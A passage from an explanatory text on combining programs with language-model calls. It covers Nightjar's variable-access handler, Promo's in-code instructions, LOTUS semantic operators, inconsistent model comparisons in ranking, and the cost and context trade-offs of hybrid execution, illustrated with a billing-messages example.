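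In their main example, a loop reads a user's requests about a graph of scientific papers and the papers that cite them. The prompt inside the loop mentions `<query>` and `<graph>`, which the model may read, and `<:response>`, which it must assign. The model can't act on these variables by itself. It issues an explicit request, and a piece of ordinary code called a handler carries out the request or refuses it. If the user types "Exit, please.", this happens:

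1. The model requests `Lookup` for the variable `query`.
2. The handler checks that the prompt names this variable and returns the text "Exit, please."
3. The model requests `Goto` with the label for `break`, Python's command for leaving a loop.
4. The handler leaves the loop and doesn't return to the prompt.

Another request, `Assign`, sets a variable, and three more create, read and change objects in the program's memory. The handler does not let the prompt end until `response` has a value, and it allows `break` only inside a loop. In the final version of Nightjar, the model can also run Python code on the shared variables with the `Eval` and `Exec` requests.

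Cheng and colleagues wrote 25 test programs and compared Nightjar with versions that convert data to and from text by hand:

| | Hand-written conversion | Nightjar |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 42.0 lines | 25.1 lines |
| Tests passed, Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% | 85% |
| Average time, Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.0 seconds | 25.9 seconds |
| Tests passed, GPT-4.1 | 74% | 78% |
| Average time, GPT-4.1 | 4.5 seconds | 19.6 seconds |

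The researchers designed the test set for programs that share state, so it probably favours Nightjar. Nightjar also needs a capable model. With GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller model, it passed 40% of the tests, compared with 68% for the hand-written versions.

In another experiment, a model turned each prompt into Python before the program ran. The resulting code passed only 36% of the tests with Claude and 45% with GPT-4.1, because it couldn't adapt to values that appeared while the program was running.

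Letting a model change variables introduces new ways for state to go wrong. In 125 runs for each model, Cheng and colleagues attributed one failure by Claude and five by GPT-4.1 to an incorrect operation on the program's state. Faulty reasoning or arithmetic caused many more failures, 41 for Claude and 47 for GPT-4.1. The handler also rejected 70 requests from GPT-4.1 that involved variables the model wasn't allowed to use.

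In one failed run, the user asked the model to update the graph so that paper 5 cites paper 14. For each paper, the graph stores the set of papers that cite it, so the model should have added 5 to the set for paper 14. The printed trace shows that the model instead checked the set for paper 5, found 14 already there, and finished without changing the graph. The prompt specified the direction of the links, so this was an execution error rather than a gap in the prompt.

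Marking a variable as readable doesn't protect its contents either. The example prompt marks `graph` only for reading but still tells the model to update it, and the update works because the model receives a reference to the original object. The model is less likely to change the original by mistake if the program passes it a copy, accepts only a verdict and assigns that verdict itself. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Nightjar's safety mechanisms are incomplete.

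### Instructions inside Racket code

*AI-Assisted Embedding of Natural-Language Instructions into Racket with Runtime-Aware AI Execution* (Xie, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Tokyo, presents a system called Promo. A programmer writes ordinary code in the language Racket and puts plain-English instructions in square brackets. When the program runs, a model turns the instructions into Racket code, which Racket then runs. The model has access to the current values of the program's variables when it writes this code.

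These values can supply some details that an instruction leaves out. One of Xie's examples, "sort the rows", gives neither the sort key nor the direction. A model that sees the text values "10" and "2" in a column can infer that the program should compare them as numbers. But the values don't show whether the programmer wants the highest or the lowest first.

Showing the model the current values raised the share of successful runs from 67.7% to 81.0% in tests on 48 programs, with ten runs each. It helped with 12 programs, made no difference to 32 and harmed four, one of which fell from ten successful runs to six. Xie suggests that the model may have written code that fitted the visible values but not the general case.

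Promo also checks for ambiguity while the programmer types. A second model labels each instruction "pass", "warning" or "error" and explains why. For example, `[convert into poly]` received a warning because it doesn't specify how to turn a piece of text into a polynomial.

The evidence for this checker is weak. Programs without a warning or error succeeded in 81.75% of runs, and those with a warning succeeded in 76.7%. Only six programs had warnings, so the difference is about three runs out of 60. The two programs labelled "error" succeeded in 80% of runs. A warning is still a reason to reread the instruction.

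### What counts as correct in a database

Some database systems let people filter, join and sort records using conditions in plain English. *Semantic Operators* (2024) describes one of them, LOTUS, and formally defines what counts as a correct result. Each operation has a "gold algorithm", a reference procedure that specifies the model's input for each call. For a filter, the model judges every row separately. For a join, which matches rows from two tables, it judges every possible pair. To find the best few rows, it compares rows two at a time.

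These reference procedures can take a lot of computation, so LOTUS also has faster versions. A faster version is correct if it reaches a chosen accuracy relative to the reference procedure, with a chosen probability. Suppose the reference filter keeps 100 rows, the accuracy targets are 0.9, and the allowed probability of failure is 0.1. In at least 90% of cases, the faster filter must keep at least 90 of those 100 rows, and at least 90% of the rows it keeps must be among those 100.

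LOTUS first scores every row with a small model. It keeps the rows with high scores, drops those with low scores, and sends the rest to a larger model. It sets the two cut-offs using a sample that both models have judged. In a fact-checking test with targets of 0.9 and an allowed failure probability of 0.2, the program ran 1.7 times as fast with this method and kept 99.8% of its original accuracy.

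"Correct" here means close to the larger model's decisions, which may not match what the writer wanted. In the billing example, suppose the writer wants to exclude M3, the message about a wrong price, but the larger model labels it relevant. A faster filter that excludes M3 is then wrong by this definition. The definition fixes how the system calls the model but leaves the criterion as vague as the writer's wording.

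A filter may also return different rows when moved from LOTUS to BlendSQL, even with the same model and wording. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators* (Su, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares such systems and shows that most filters judge one candidate per call, but BlendSQL puts all the candidates into a single prompt. Other items in a prompt can affect the verdict on each candidate.

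For ranking, the definition in *Semantic Operators* assumes that the model's comparisons form a total and consistent order, although a footnote allows a looser version for noisy comparisons. LOTUS picks one row, called the pivot, compares every other row with it, and continues with the group that contains the places it still needs to fill. Suppose the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the query asks for the single best row:

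| Pivot | Row that beats it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | C |
| B | A | A |
| C | B | B |

LOTUS can choose the pivot by text similarity instead of at random, which saves comparisons, and *Semantic Operators* reports no loss of accuracy from this. That holds if the comparisons are consistent, but if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the winner depends on the pivot.

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, point out that ties can also be inconsistent: a model may judge A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. If it prefers C to A, a sort that swaps neighbours only when the right one is better leaves the order A, B, C unchanged, because it never compares A with C. No tie rule in the code could fix such contradictions, because they are in the model's answers. To reduce them, Huang and colleagues reword the prompt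 in several ways and remove inconsistent patterns of comparisons before ranking.

### The billing prompt as a program

The first draft of the billing prompt had three gaps and eight readings. In Python, it could look like this:

```
kept = []
for m in messages:
    if is_relevant(m.text) and not any(is_duplicate(m.text, k.text) for k in kept):
        kept.append(m)
result = sorted(kept, key=lambda m: m.urgency, reverse=True)[:2]
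```

The two helpers call a model and convert its answers to true or false. Python does everything else. It visits the messages in order, stores the contents of `kept`, and sorts by urgency, highest first. Since `sorted` leaves tied items in their original order, M1 comes before M4.

That leaves four readings, which depend on whether M3 is relevant and whether M2 is a duplicate. They return three different lists, [M3, M1], [M1, M4] and [M1, M2], down from six. Sorting from lowest to highest and taking the last two messages would favour later ones instead, so when M3 is relevant, it would select M3 and M4 rather than M3 and M1. The writer should therefore still run the probe inputs for ties, though one run is enough if the helpers' answers are fixed.

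The helpers need the same definitions and examples as they would in a text prompt, but code can enforce the form of their answers. If the only valid answers are "yes", "no" and "unclear", the program can reject anything else and repeat the call. It can also put every "unclear" message in a separate list, instead of relying on the model to do so.

A program can make a helper return the same value each time it is called on a message by saving the first verdict and reusing it. Cheng and colleagues suggest reusing stored responses because their GPT-4.1 runs weren't deterministic even at temperature 0.

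### More calls and less context

Hybrid execution often needs far more model calls. With the definitions from the finished billing prompt, the four messages need six calls, four for relevance and two to compare M2 and M4 with M1. A text prompt needs only one. If all n messages are relevant and none is a duplicate, the program makes

n + n(n − 1)/2

calls. This is 5,050 for 100 messages and about 50 million for 10,000. At that scale the writer would need a cheaper procedure, such as comparing only messages from the same customer, and that procedure could give different results.

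Sorting can be just as expensive if the model has to compare items in pairs. *Sema* (2026), which describes another database system of this kind, uses selection sort as its reference method. For 100 rows, that takes 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 comparisons. The billing program avoids these comparisons because the messages already have urgency numbers, which Python can sort without a model.

Separate calls can run at the same time if they don't depend on each other. The relevance checks could all start together, but the duplicate checks have to wait, because the program can't determine which messages to compare until it has processed the earlier ones.

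Judging each item alone prevents the other items from influencing the verdict, but it also removes information that might help. A customer may write, "Same problem as yesterday, still not fixed." If the prompt included all the messages, the model could find yesterday's complaint, but it can't identify the problem from this message alone. The program would have to find the earlier message and pass it to the helper.

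The same loss affects rankings. *BlitzRank* (2026) notes that scoring documents independently allows parallel calls but discards information about how they compare. *Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that scoring typically does well when the ranking depends on facts, such as athletes' heights, while the comparisons used in LOTUS do very well on tasks that require understanding sentences. A writer who needs to rank complaints by how angry they sound may therefore have to pay for model calls that compare them.

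Somebody also has to write and maintain the program. The hand-written programs in Cheng and colleagues' tests averaged 42 lines, but one had 207. A bug in the code can affect every run in the same way. If a model writes the code, running it creates a security risk. Li and colleagues say a deployed version of their system would need safeguards against harmful code.

### When a text prompt is enough

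A text prompt is often enough for a short, one-off task whose result a person will read and check. For example, finding M1 and M4 by hand among the four billing messages takes less time than writing a program. A text prompt may also be enough when any reasonable order will do, or when a capable model has only a few steps to follow and an occasional mistake does little harm.

Tasks that are almost entirely judgement also gain little from code. On the language tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, Chain of Code and chain-of-thought prompting both averaged 74%. On Ruin Names, where the goal is to find the funniest small change to a name, Chain of Code scored 55%, compared with 70% for chain-of-thought prompting.

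A simpler option than a full program is to have the model judge all the messages in one prompt and return a table with each message's number and verdicts, which a spreadsheet can then filter, sort and count. The messages may still influence each other's verdicts, so this works best when most of them are clear cases. But the order and totals will be exact for the verdicts in the table, and the writer can correct a verdict by hand without running the model again.
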